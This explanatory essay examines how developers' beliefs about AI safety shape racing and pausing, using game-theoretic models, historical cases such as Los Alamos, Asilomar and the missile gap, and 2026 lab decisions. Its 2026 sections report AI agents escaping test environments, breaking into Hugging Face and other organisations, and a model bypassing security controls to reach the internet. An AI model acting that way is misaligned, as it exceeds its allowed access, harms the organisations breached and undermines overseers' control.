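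*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, objects that history doesn't support the case for conformity, and says that Bostrom and colleagues concede this. People who ignored the majority have done a great deal of good, which is a strong objection to a general rule against acting alone. The objection is weaker for a project that could cause an irreversible catastrophe, because a history of mostly successful gambles is little evidence about one the world couldn't recover from losing.

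The curse explains who starts a dangerous project or refuses to stop it, but not how fast that developer will go or which tests it will skip. It also complicates efforts to help the careful side. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* considers who should receive cheaper computing power when two competitors disagree about the danger. It is usually better to subsidise the more cautious competitor if the other sees almost no risk, but sometimes better to subsidise the less cautious one if they disagree less sharply.

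### Less need to cut corners

The argument that confidence reduces racing starts from the trade-off between safety and speed. A developer that has found quick, reliable methods can use them and still compete.

*Racing to the Precipice*, the model in which each team gives up some capability for safety, supports this. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* explains that the range of teams' capabilities in that model measures how hard the technology is to build compared with how hard it is to make safe. If teams had to give up only a quarter as much capability for full safety, the effect would therefore be the same as quadrupling the range, which cut the chance of disaster by about two thirds in the earlier two-team example.

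This prediction differs so much from that of risk compensation because the teams' capabilities are fixed. When safety gets easier, they can't respond by building a more powerful system. The companies in Trager's model can choose a more powerful system, so some or all of the safety improvement goes into performance. The hopeful result is more plausible for precautions that take little extra work, such as a quick automatic test, than for discoveries that make a new class of systems seem usable.

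It also matters whether a developer is confident because precautions are easy to take or because it considers them unnecessary. A developer whose tests are effective and easy to run will run them, but one that is already sure its system is safe will see little point in testing, however easy it is. Both may release their systems equally fast, so outsiders can't tell them apart by speed alone.

### Spending a lead on care

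In *Racing to the Precipice*, a developer that is ahead can slow down for safety and still win. Some people therefore argue that a responsible developer should first race to get ahead and then use the lead for safety work.

Whether a developer would race or hold back depends on how much safer it believes care would make its system. Suppose the leader has an 80 percent chance of winning if it races and a 60 percent chance if it holds back. As before, the rival's system is 60 percent safe and enmity is 0.5.

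| Leader's own safety: racing / with care | Advantage of racing when the contest is even | Advantage of racing with the lead |
|---|---|---|
| 90% / 95% | +0.17 | +0.09 |
| 70% / 95% | +0.07 | −0.07 |

A lead gives a developer time to take more care, but only a developer with some doubts about its system has a reason to use that time. The more doubtful developer therefore holds back when it has a lead, while the more confident one keeps racing because it thinks extra time would fix little.

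The plan also requires a developer to race first, which may shrink the lead it hopes to use for safety. In *Racing to the Precipice*, with an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level falls from 0.6 to 0.2 when a rival speeds up and cuts the lead from 0.3 to 0.1. A developer that is already ahead has a better case for using its lead for safety than a developer in second place has for racing to get one.

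### Sharing safety methods with a rival

If developers race less when they trust a rival's system, a developer could try to create that trust by sharing what it knows about safety. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) proposes that leading AI companies work together on safety research to avoid a race to the bottom.

A developer can share with its rival either evidence that its own system is safe, such as test results, or methods for making the rival's system safer. These two kinds of sharing can have opposite effects on the rival's behavior.

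Suppose the developer's system is 90 percent safe, but the rival initially thinks it is only 50 percent safe. The rival considers its own system 60 percent safe if it races and 85 percent safe if it takes care. Its enmity is 0.5, its chances of winning are the same as before, and the developer races throughout. If all the safety estimates are accurate except the rival's initial estimate for the developer's system, the model gives these results.

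| What the developer shares | Rival's own safety: racing / with care | Rival's advantage from racing | Rival's choice | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% / 85% | +0.055 | Races | 25% |
| Its test results | 60% / 85% | −0.005 | Holds back | 11% |
| Test results and some methods | 70% / 85% | +0.045 | Races | 20% |
| Test results and its best methods | 90% / 95% | +0.125 | Races | 10% |

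After seeing the test results, the rival believes losing would be less dangerous, so it narrowly prefers to hold back. A modest improvement to its own system then makes racing attractive again, and the chance of disaster nearly doubles. With the best methods, the rival is most eager to race, but the chance of disaster is the lowest in the table. Sharing can therefore make a contest both faster and safer, so whether the developers slow down is not enough to judge its benefit.

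Stafford and colleagues give similar advice, based on their model of competing states. They suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share safety work until it can make the most powerful technology much safer, because a small advance may only encourage states to use it. They cite fully autonomous weapons, which major powers have refrained from fielding for fear of terrible mistakes. If safety research made these weapons somewhat safer, governments might use them despite substantial remaining risks. Researchers could instead improve a less powerful version, so that states choose it over the dangerous one. The warning applies less when enmity between states is high, because they then accept great risks anyway.

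A leader can also be more patient when it expects its rival to be cautious. In one of Stafford and colleagues' examples, the leader holds off deploying anything because it expects that a rival who catches up will use only the safer version of the technology. Waiting gives the rival time to close the gap, but the leader accepts this because a contest between two cautious states is less dangerous. The leader has to believe that its rival will be cautious, and the rival's assurance may not be enough to convince it, even when backed by test results the rival has selected itself. Results that the leader can check for itself, or that come from an evaluator both sides trust, would be more convincing.

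## What have developers believed about safety, and did it change what they did?

In theory, a developer who believes its technology is safe has more reason to race. To tell whether real developers act on such beliefs, we need to know why they stopped or continued. They may have changed their minds about the danger, reacted to an accident or a rival, or given in to public pressure. Physicists, geneticists and flu researchers all had to decide whether to stop or continue in the past, and AI companies faced several such decisions in 2026.

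### Los Alamos and the fear of burning the air

In July 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct the Los Alamos laboratory, gathered a few physicists in Berkeley to plan an atomic bomb. One of them, Edward Teller, asked whether the bomb's heat could make nitrogen in the air fuse. Fusion releases energy, so if the reaction heated the surrounding air faster than heat escaped, it would spread around the world. Hans Bethe calculated that this was extremely unlikely.

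Oppenheimer told his superior, Arthur Compton, that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. In his memoir *Atomic Quest* (1956), Compton recalled agreeing that nobody must build the bomb unless the calculations firmly ruled this out. He thought it better to live under the Nazis than to risk the end of mankind. He later told the novelist Pearl Buck that he would have stopped if the odds of disaster had been above about three in a million. Bethe denied that there had ever been a real chance of one.

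Konopinski, Marvin and Teller set out the full calculation in *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (1946), a year after the first test. They compared the energy fusion would release with the energy the hot air would lose as radiation. Even on pessimistic assumptions, the losses exceeded the energy released at every temperature. The margin was narrowest, a factor of about 1.6, at temperatures far above what the bombs of the time could reach. The three physicists still called for more work, because the argument was complicated and rested on few experiments.

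The Manhattan Project physicists feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first, so they felt intense pressure to compete. They continued because they had convinced themselves that a bomb would not ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton's account suggests that they would have stopped if they had still thought it might, but he wrote the account more than a decade later and never had to make that choice.

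Their confidence was justified, but a later Los Alamos calculation was badly wrong. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb expected an explosion equal to about 6 million tons of TNT, because they had assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would add almost nothing. It added so much that the explosion reached 15 million tons, and the fallout sickened Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

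### Geneticists who stopped before anyone was hurt

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that could cause tumours into bacteria of a species that lives in the human gut, but he postponed the experiment after other scientists objected. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues, including two inventors of the main method, published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to postpone experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and experiments that would use DNA from tumour viruses. The group acknowledged that it was responding to a possible danger that nobody had demonstrated.

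As far as anyone knows, laboratories complied with the pause. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for experiments judged more dangerous, and not to do the riskiest ones. Some also hoped to act before lawmakers did, and lawyers at the meeting warned the scientists that they could be liable for accidents.

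Doubts about safety influenced this decision, but acting on them required little sacrifice. The leading researchers stopped together, so none of them fell behind the others, and they gave up only a few experiments for some months. Hardly anyone was making money from the technique yet. Genentech, the first company built on it, started in 1976.

Competition soon grew stronger, as three groups raced to make insulin in bacteria under the new rules. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, used a DNA carrier that the National Institutes of Health had not yet certified. A Harvard group took its work to a high-security military laboratory in England to meet the rules for human genes. Genentech and its partners avoided the strictest precautions by building their insulin genes chemically, and they finished first, in 1978. By then many biologists thought the original fears were exaggerated,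 so competition and a weaker belief in the danger may both have led researchers to resist the rules.

### Flu researchers who stopped without doubting themselves

The flu researchers who paused in 2012 believed their work was safe. Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin had each made forms of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets. H5N1 rarely infects people, but it had killed more than half of those with confirmed infections. In December 2011 an American advisory board asked the two groups and their journals to leave out details that would help others repeat the experiments. In January Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a 60-day pause.

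In January 2012, flu researchers paused work on making H5N1 bird flu more transmissible. They included two rival groups that had made the virus spread between ferrets. The researchers assured the public that trained staff had done the work in secure laboratories, and said they needed time to explain its benefits. They paused because of public alarm rather than any doubts of their own. The pause lasted about a year but had little effect on the competition between the two groups, because both had already finished the disputed experiments, which they published in 2012.

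Accidents led to the next halt. In 2014, after its own laboratories had mishandled anthrax and bird flu samples, the US government stopped funding experiments that might make influenza and two kinds of coronavirus more dangerous. The halt lasted until December 2017. Neither Fouchier's nor Kawaoka's laboratory had caused the accidents, and the researchers whose work was stopped still believed it was safe.

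### Why people who feared AI built it

Several founders of today's AI companies feared the technology before they began to build it. Shortly before he co-founded OpenAI in 2015, Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. *Making Sense of the Death Race* quotes this statement. It is a companion essay to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligence would kill everyone. In a May 2015 email to Elon Musk, later made public in a lawsuit, Altman doubted that anyone could stop AI and thought that someone other than Google should build it first.

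OpenAI's 2018 charter promised that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and help it. The promise depends on OpenAI trusting the rival, and OpenAI alone makes that judgement. OpenAI and Anthropic still compete, although both describe themselves as careful.

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, recounts their reasoning in a November 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He believed developers could change the odds of disaster by working carefully, so he rejected the idea that building AI was like rolling dice. He also hoped that rivals would copy Anthropic's methods, partly to attract employees who cared about safety. Amodei calls this a "race to the top", and says it does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. But he admits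 that a company has more influence when it leads, and that leading speeds up the whole field.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that such a company draws its rivals into two races, one towards superintelligence and one towards better standards. He considers this a bad trade because he thinks even Anthropic's standards are far too low.

An early decision shows both Anthropic's caution and the limits of that caution. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic said it had trained the first version of its chatbot Claude in spring 2022 but kept it for safety research. It released Claude after other companies' public systems had narrowed the gap, which removed much of the reason for waiting.

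According to If Anyone Builds It, Musk said in 2025 that he had dragged his feet on AI because he did not want to make "Terminator real". He then realised that "it's happening whether I do it or not", and preferred to take part rather than watch. He still thought AI might turn out badly, so his view of what others would do had changed more than his view of the danger.

### How far the experts disagree

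Expert opinion varies so much that a developer can find support for almost any decision. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) notes that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99 percent, while the AI pioneer Yann LeCun puts it near zero. In a large survey by the research group AI Impacts, about 40 percent of researchers gave catastrophic outcomes more than a 10 percent chance.

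To find out why they disagree, Field surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning. People who saw future AI as a tool without goals of its own also tended to think that its users could switch it off and that others overstated the danger. People who expected advanced AI to develop drives such as self-preservation worried more. The table gives each group's average agreement with four statements, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

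| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| People generally overstate catastrophic risks | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

As the theory predicts, respondents who wanted AGI soon trusted the off switch more than those who wanted nobody ever to build AGI, with an average of 3.4 compared with 1.8. But the survey measured what people wanted, and most respondents had no say over how fast a leading company moved.

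The least worried respondents also knew the least about safety research. Of all respondents, 63 percent had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. It is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. Field concludes that safety researchers should explain their basic ideas better. But the lack of worry could also explain the lack of knowledge, since people who think a danger is remote have little reason to read about it. The sample is also weak, because only a tenth of those invited replied, and most of the roughly ten safety researchers came from a fellowship to which Field also belonged.

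More discussion may not bring people who are worried about AI risk and people who are sceptical of it closer together. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg and colleagues had 22 forecasters and experts look for evidence that might change their minds. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent and the sceptical group put it at 0.12 percent, and neither changed its estimate much. The participants expected the answer to one of the best questions they found, which would be known by 2030, to close only about a twentieth of the gap.

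Many people inside the leading AI companies are worried about safety. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research into making AI do what its makers intend) at Anthropic, gave one of the estimates below in a September 2026 post, which Axios quotes in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. The others come from *If Anyone Builds It*.

| Who | Estimate | Of what |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 10 to 25% | Something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation |
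| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Over 10% | AI killing all humans within a decade |
| Shane Legg, Google DeepMind | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" | Human extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI |
| A former head of OpenAI's superintelligence alignment team | 10 to 90% | A catastrophe as serious as human extinction |

The low end of Amodei's range is more than 30,000 times the limit that Compton remembered. The comparison is rough, because Compton meant the end of all life and Amodei may also mean disasters that people would survive. AI could also cure diseases and make people richer, so its developers may accept a risk that they would refuse for a bomb. Still, believing that the danger is substantial has not been enough to make these developers stop.

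### Promises that depended on rivals

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every other company and country paused too. He said he thought he would. Amodei was confident that he and Hassabis could work something out if their two companies were the only competitors. But he thought it would be very hard to enforce an agreement with America's rivals abroad, who were building the same technology at a similar pace.

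Both men were describing an assurance game. It cost them nothing to say so, because nobody had offered such a pause.

Concern about rivals led Anthropic to weaken a written promise. Since 2023 the company had pledged to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic had not announced that it now thought the technology was safer, but argued that if careful developers stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace.

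Meanwhile, Anthropic was holding back a model, which shows that a written policy may reveal little about conduct. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical post on the blog Tech Trenches, cites Amodei's later statement that Anthropic withheld Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws, from February to June. Amodei thought Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by doing so. If so, Anthropic delayed the release because it believed in a specific danger, and its lead allowed it to wait. *Racing to the Precipice* predicts that a leading developer will use its lead in this way.

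### What changed after the agents got out

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack. The agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI also moved resources into safety.

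Anthropic's models broke into three organisations during badly configured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). By the start of September, Anthropic, like OpenAI, had paused some reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful actions, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*.

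Both companies paused because of accidents. Their leaders had warned for years that AI might act against its makers' wishes, but the companies had gone ahead with this training anyway. Each company seems to have paused without waiting for the other to promise the same. But they paused within weeks of each other, so neither lost as much ground as it would have by stopping alone.

The pauses were also short and partial. OpenAI began releasing a new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, six days after it restarted its largest run. It went back to full-scale training once it trusted its safeguards enough.

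### September's change of tone

Three days after the launch, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the essay *An Alien Mind*. According to Axios, he wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Two days later Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced that he was leaving. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Hubinger agreed with Coxon about the danger but stayed. He said that Anthropic was trying its best, though it had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe.

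On the day Coxon announced his departure, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that America could not pause because the Chinese would not. Altman had begun to look for a solution to the same problem among companies. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Altman had discussed with staff a voluntary pause, to be coordinated with rival laboratories.

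On 12 September Amodei published his call for a slowdown, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he said he had hardened his position because AI was playing a growing role in building its own successors and because of the attack on Hugging Face. An accident at OpenAI had therefore helped change the position of OpenAI's main competitor. Amodei thought even an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used the time well.

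Amodei trusts systems built carefully but not ones built at full speed, and that kind of confidence gives a developer a reason to slow down. Altman replied the same day that he agreed, and Musk wrote that Amodei was "right", according to Financial Express' *'We must slow the pace'*.

OpenAI's next halt followed another accident, eight days after that exchange. A model in training got round security controls and reached the internet without permission, and OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models. On 28 September, Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the limits its users set.

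OpenAI's decision to shelve the model is among the clearest cases of a company changing course because it doubted its own system. It had a finished product and strong competitors, but it cancelled the release because of test results, before the model had caused any known harm outside the company. However, OpenAI had just had two embarrassing escapes, and a third from a product on sale would have been worse for business. It could also keep selling the earlier Astra, so shelving the new model did not leave the market to Anthropic.

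### A delay without an accident

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic wanted better alignment and better protection against theft of the model, and that no incident had prompted the delay. He calls six weeks very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the gap were three months, the delay would use up half of it.

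Anthropic made other sacrifices. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reported that the company had moved dozens of technical employees into safety and related work, many of them from the teams that train models, and was moving more than 100 others. When a model advanced the state of the art, Anthropic would also try waiting 14 days before using it to help make later models more capable. Smaller research projects continued, which would make up part of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026).

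Of the year's decisions, Anthropic's delay comes closest to being driven by belief alone. But Amodei had said in September that the Hugging Face attack helped persuade him, so an accident probably shaped that belief. OpenAI's halt that month may also have made it easier for Anthropic to wait. The delay does not mean that Anthropic would stop for good, since Amodei still considers a full pause neither possible nor desirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build AI first. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

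Whether six weeks is a serious response depends on how hard the problem is. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland would pause research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China were determined to race regardless, he would resume research as slowly as America could without losing. He and Amodei both want to keep authoritarian states from winning, and they disagree mainly about how much time safety needs.

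Hours after Amodei's announcement, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they give human control as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit it. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than lose that control. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that they also argued that the competitive disadvantage from their September pause showed the need for common standards, which would let a company be careful without losing ground. A company that expects caution to put it at a disadvantage has a reason to want its rivals held to the same limits, whether or not it is sincere about the danger.

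### Whether the companies mean what they say

Outsiders cannot easily check the delay because, as Tech Trenches points out, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule and Anthropic alone decides when it is ready. The company had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" on 26 October, as a risk to investors in its filing to sell shares to the public. That makes the delay more believable, because a false statement in such a filing is illegal. It also means investors knew about the delay weeks before Amodei presented it as an example of responsible conduct.

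A slowdown can also bring commercial benefits. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 percent on the morning of the announcement, eleven days after they began trading, but index funds had to buy the shares that day anyway, so the rise does not show that investors welcomed the delay. In early September, according to Siddiqui, OpenAI was short of computing power and had stopped taking new subscribers for its $200 plan. A company in that position gives up less by training more slowly.

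Lobbying is another reason for doubt. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, said that technology companies often say one thing in public and pay lobbyists to do the opposite. Axios reports that he pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. Such lobbying suggests that some of the developers' caution does not extend to accepting outside control. It does not prove that their warnings are false, because a developer who believed its own warnings might still oppose a badly written law.

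People can also state a belief sincerely without acting as if it were true. *If Anyone Builds It* suggests that some executives accept the arguments for catastrophe but do not really expect one to kill their friends and families. It also says that talk of danger helped some of them win attention and funding around 2015. This diagnosis is a guess about other people's minds, and the essay's backers campaign against building superintelligence. If the guess is right, a leader's stated estimate of a 10 or 25 percent chance of catastrophe is a poor guide to how that leader will behave.

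The people who run and staff these companies are not a random sample either. If Anyone Builds It observes that those who thought in 2015 that controlling superintelligence would be very hard did not found OpenAI. Coxon's departure removed another doubter from a leading laboratory. Amodei says that many recruits chose Anthropic because of its responsible practices, so its staff may be unusually worried about AI and unusually sure that Anthropic should build it. When people's beliefs determine where they work, a link between belief and conduct inside these companies does not show what would happen if someone there changed their mind.

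The cases are also few, and those of 2026 overlap. Within about three months, the same two companies suffered accidents, watched each other pause and faced growing public alarm. Nobody can know whether Amodei would have called for a slowdown that autumn without the attack on Hugging Face. A company that grew more confident about safety while its rivals stayed the same would provide better evidence. Anthropic may provide such a case in January 2027, when it has to decide whether its safety work is good enough to start training. It has said that it will wait longer if the work is not good enough.

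## What happens when rivals misjudge each other?

A developer deciding how fast to go has to guess about its rivals, and it can guess wrong in three ways. It can misjudge a rival's progress, as American planners did in the 1950s when they credited the Soviet Union with hundreds of missiles it had not built. It can misjudge a rival's intentions, believing that a rival is determined to win no matter what when it would gladly hold back. It can also believe that a rival is racing when it has dropped out or never started.

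Any of these mistakes can speed up a race that has already begun. Mistakes about intentions can also start a race between two sides that both wanted to avoid one.

### How two cautious sides end up racing

A country that buys missiles to defend itself could also use them to attack, and its neighbour can't tell which it intends. In 1950 the political scientist John Herz coined the term "security dilemma" for situations like this, in which steps one side takes to protect itself make the other less secure.

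In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Robert Jervis described how rivals' misjudgments can reinforce themselves, a process he called the spiral model. A country buying missiles knows that its own intentions are peaceful and assumes that its neighbour knows this too. When the neighbour also buys missiles, the first country sees no innocent reason for it, concludes that the neighbour is hostile, and buys more.

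The assurance game in the first section shows how little doubt about a rival can lead a developer to race. Each developer scores 50 if both pace, 5 if both race, 38 if it races alone and −10 if it paces alone. It therefore paces only if it thinks its rival is more than about 56 percent likely to pace.

Suppose both developers have these preferences, but each is sure only of its own. Each thinks there is a 70 percent chance that the other is also cautious and a 30 percent chance that it will race no matter what. Pacing then has an expected value of 32 and racing 28, so both pace.

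Suppose one developer buys a large stock of chips in case supplies run short. Its rival thinks a determined racer would certainly have done this, and a cautious developer would have done it half the time. The chance that the buyer is cautious falls from 70 to 54 percent (0.35 divided by 0.65). That is just below the threshold, so the rival starts to race. The buyer then races too, because racing gives it 5 and holding back gives it −10. Both end up with 5 instead of 50, and each now has the other's racing as evidence that it was a determined racer from the start.

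Trust also has to be mutual. A developer could be certain its rival prefers restraint and still have to race if it thinks the rival distrusts it. A distrustful rival will race, and holding back while the other races brings the worst outcome.

Andrew Kydd, who put the spiral model into mathematical form in 1997, argues that a cautious side can win trust by making a sacrifice that a determined racer would find too great to copy. One of his examples is the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev's large cuts to his forces in the late 1980s. Suppose the buyer in the earlier example gives up some of its chips before the race starts, and that a cautious developer would do this half the time but a determined racer only one time in ten. The rival's estimate of the chance that the buyer is cautious then rises from 54 to 85 percent, and the rival keeps pacing.

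Being too trusting is also dangerous. Jervis contrasted the spiral model with a deterrence model, in which an aggressor takes restraint for weakness and pushes harder. Firmness is the right response to a determined racer but not to a cautious developer, and the two can look the same from outside. In a 1978 article, Jervis argued that the security dilemma is worst when attackers have the advantage and nobody can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. That distinction is hard to make with AI, since people can use a model that finds weaknesses in software either to fix them or to break in.

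### When knowing more is more dangerous

Learning exactly how capable a rival is can make a race more dangerous, even though it corrects misjudgements. Armstrong and colleagues showed this with three versions of a model in which teams give up safety for speed. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams.

| Range of capabilities | Enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows only its own | Each knows both |
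|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0 to 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0 to 4 | 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

The race is safest when teams have no idea where they stand, because they can't tell whether cutting safety would win them the race or only add risk to a victory they would have had anyway.

A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks if it is weak, but a weak team wins only when the other is weak too. When the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader cuts safety whenever the runner-up is close, even if both are strong. Across a wide range of capabilities, close contests are more common than contests between two weak teams, so openness does more harm than secrecy. The last row is an exception because low enmity gives the leader less reason to fear a close rival.

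In this model the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. Each state's score *k* is still its capability minus its safety, but its chance of winning is e^(*mk*) divided by the sum of e^(*mk*) for both states. The number *m* measures how decisive the scores are. When *m* is 0, both states are equally likely to win, and as *m* grows, the state with the higher score becomes almost certain to win.

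The next table applies their formulas to two states that know each other's capabilities and have an enmity of 0.5. When the states are equally capable, each chooses a safety level of 2 divided by *m* times the enmity, up to 1.

| Decisiveness (*m*) | Chance that a score 0.1 higher wins | Chance of disaster if the states are level | Chance of disaster if one is 0.5 ahead in capability |
|---|---|---|---|
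| 4 | 60% | 0% | 4% |
| 8 | 69% | 50% | 11% |
| 20 | 88% | 80% | 16% |

Learning the size of the gap can therefore make the race safer or more dangerous. In the lower two rows, states that find they are far apart compete less, while states that find they are level cut safety sharply because giving up a little safety might decide the race. When decisiveness is low, even level states see little reason to cut safety.

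Emery-Xu and colleagues compare this with a race in which each state knows only its own capability. In their main example, openness is more dangerous than secrecy only when *m* is above 6. Below that it is safer, because states that know each other's capabilities become careful more quickly as luck starts to matter more. States that don't know them change their behaviour more slowly, and a weak state that takes risks with safety has a better chance of winning. A race in which states don't know even their own capability is never more dangerous than one in which each knows only its own, but a government can't realistically avoid knowing something about its own laboratories.

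States in these models may lack information, but they never hold false beliefs, as Americans did about the missile gap. The formulas can still give a rough idea of how much a mistake would raise the chance of disaster. In the middle row of the table, that chance is 11 percent when one state is 0.5 ahead and both know it. If both wrongly think they are level, each lowers its safety to 0.5 and the chance rises to 50 percent. If the leader wrongly thinks it is behind, both states act like laggards and the chance is 37 percent.

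These results don't make secrecy a good policy. Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy can undermine trust and so make agreements harder to reach. A state that hides its progress also gives its rival a reason to suspect the worst, which can start a spiral of suspicion.

### The German bomb

German chemists split the uranium atom in December 1938. The following August, Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that the discovery could lead to extremely powerful bombs and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized. Fear of a German bomb was reasonable, since Germany had excellent physicists and a head start.

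In 1942, German officials judged that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and they kept the research small. The Americans were speeding up just as their rival dropped out. The Manhattan Project started in earnest that year, and its cost reached 0.4 percent of America's GDP by 1944, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues.

Late in 1944 an Allied intelligence mission found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, left the project that December because the reason for it had gone, but hardly anyone else left. Germany surrendered in May 1945, the Americans tested their bomb in July, and in August they dropped two on Japan. Einstein told *Newsweek* in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

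The United States started the Manhattan Project partly because it overestimated Germany's progress toward an atomic bomb. The project continued after American officials discovered the mistake. By then the bomb was nearly ready, America was still at war with Japan, and some officials were already thinking about the Soviet Union.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also use this case to support their claim about decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so extra effort might have achieved nothing. Many scientists still published their results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the Americans greatly increased their spending. But the United States had also entered the war in December 1941, which could explain the increase just as well.

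### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, that October. Its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force forecast that the Soviet Union would have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1960, according to Minval Politika's *Гонка ИИ выходит из-под контроля*, a Russian-language summary of an article in *Foreign Policy*. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in the 1960 presidential election.

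The missile gap was in America's favour. When the Americans found this out in 1961, they had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues put the American total at more than 1,000 by 1965, so most of the build-up came after the Americans knew they were ahead. The Soviet Union then set out to catch up, and by 1970 it had more of these missiles than America.

Khrushchev hoped that the Americans would think themselves too far behind to compete. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the Americans might have given up if he had backed his boasts with proof. That is doubtful, because Sputnik proved that the Soviets were ahead and made the Americans hurry. They launched their own satellite less than four months later. Emery-Xu and colleagues reply that the two countries were close in the space race, and that openness discourages only a state that is far behind.

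They also contrast Sputnik with South Africa, which built six nuclear weapons in secret without prompting its rivals to do the same. These examples fit the theory, but they are few, and other explanations are easy to find. The Soviet Union had much stronger reasons to compete with America than South Africa's neighbours had to build a bomb. The missile gap was also part of an ordinary arms race, so it is only a rough guide to a race for a new technology.

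### The Soviet biological weapons programme

President Nixon ended America's offensive biological weapons programme in November 1969. In April 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing and stockpiling such weapons but does not provide for routine inspections.

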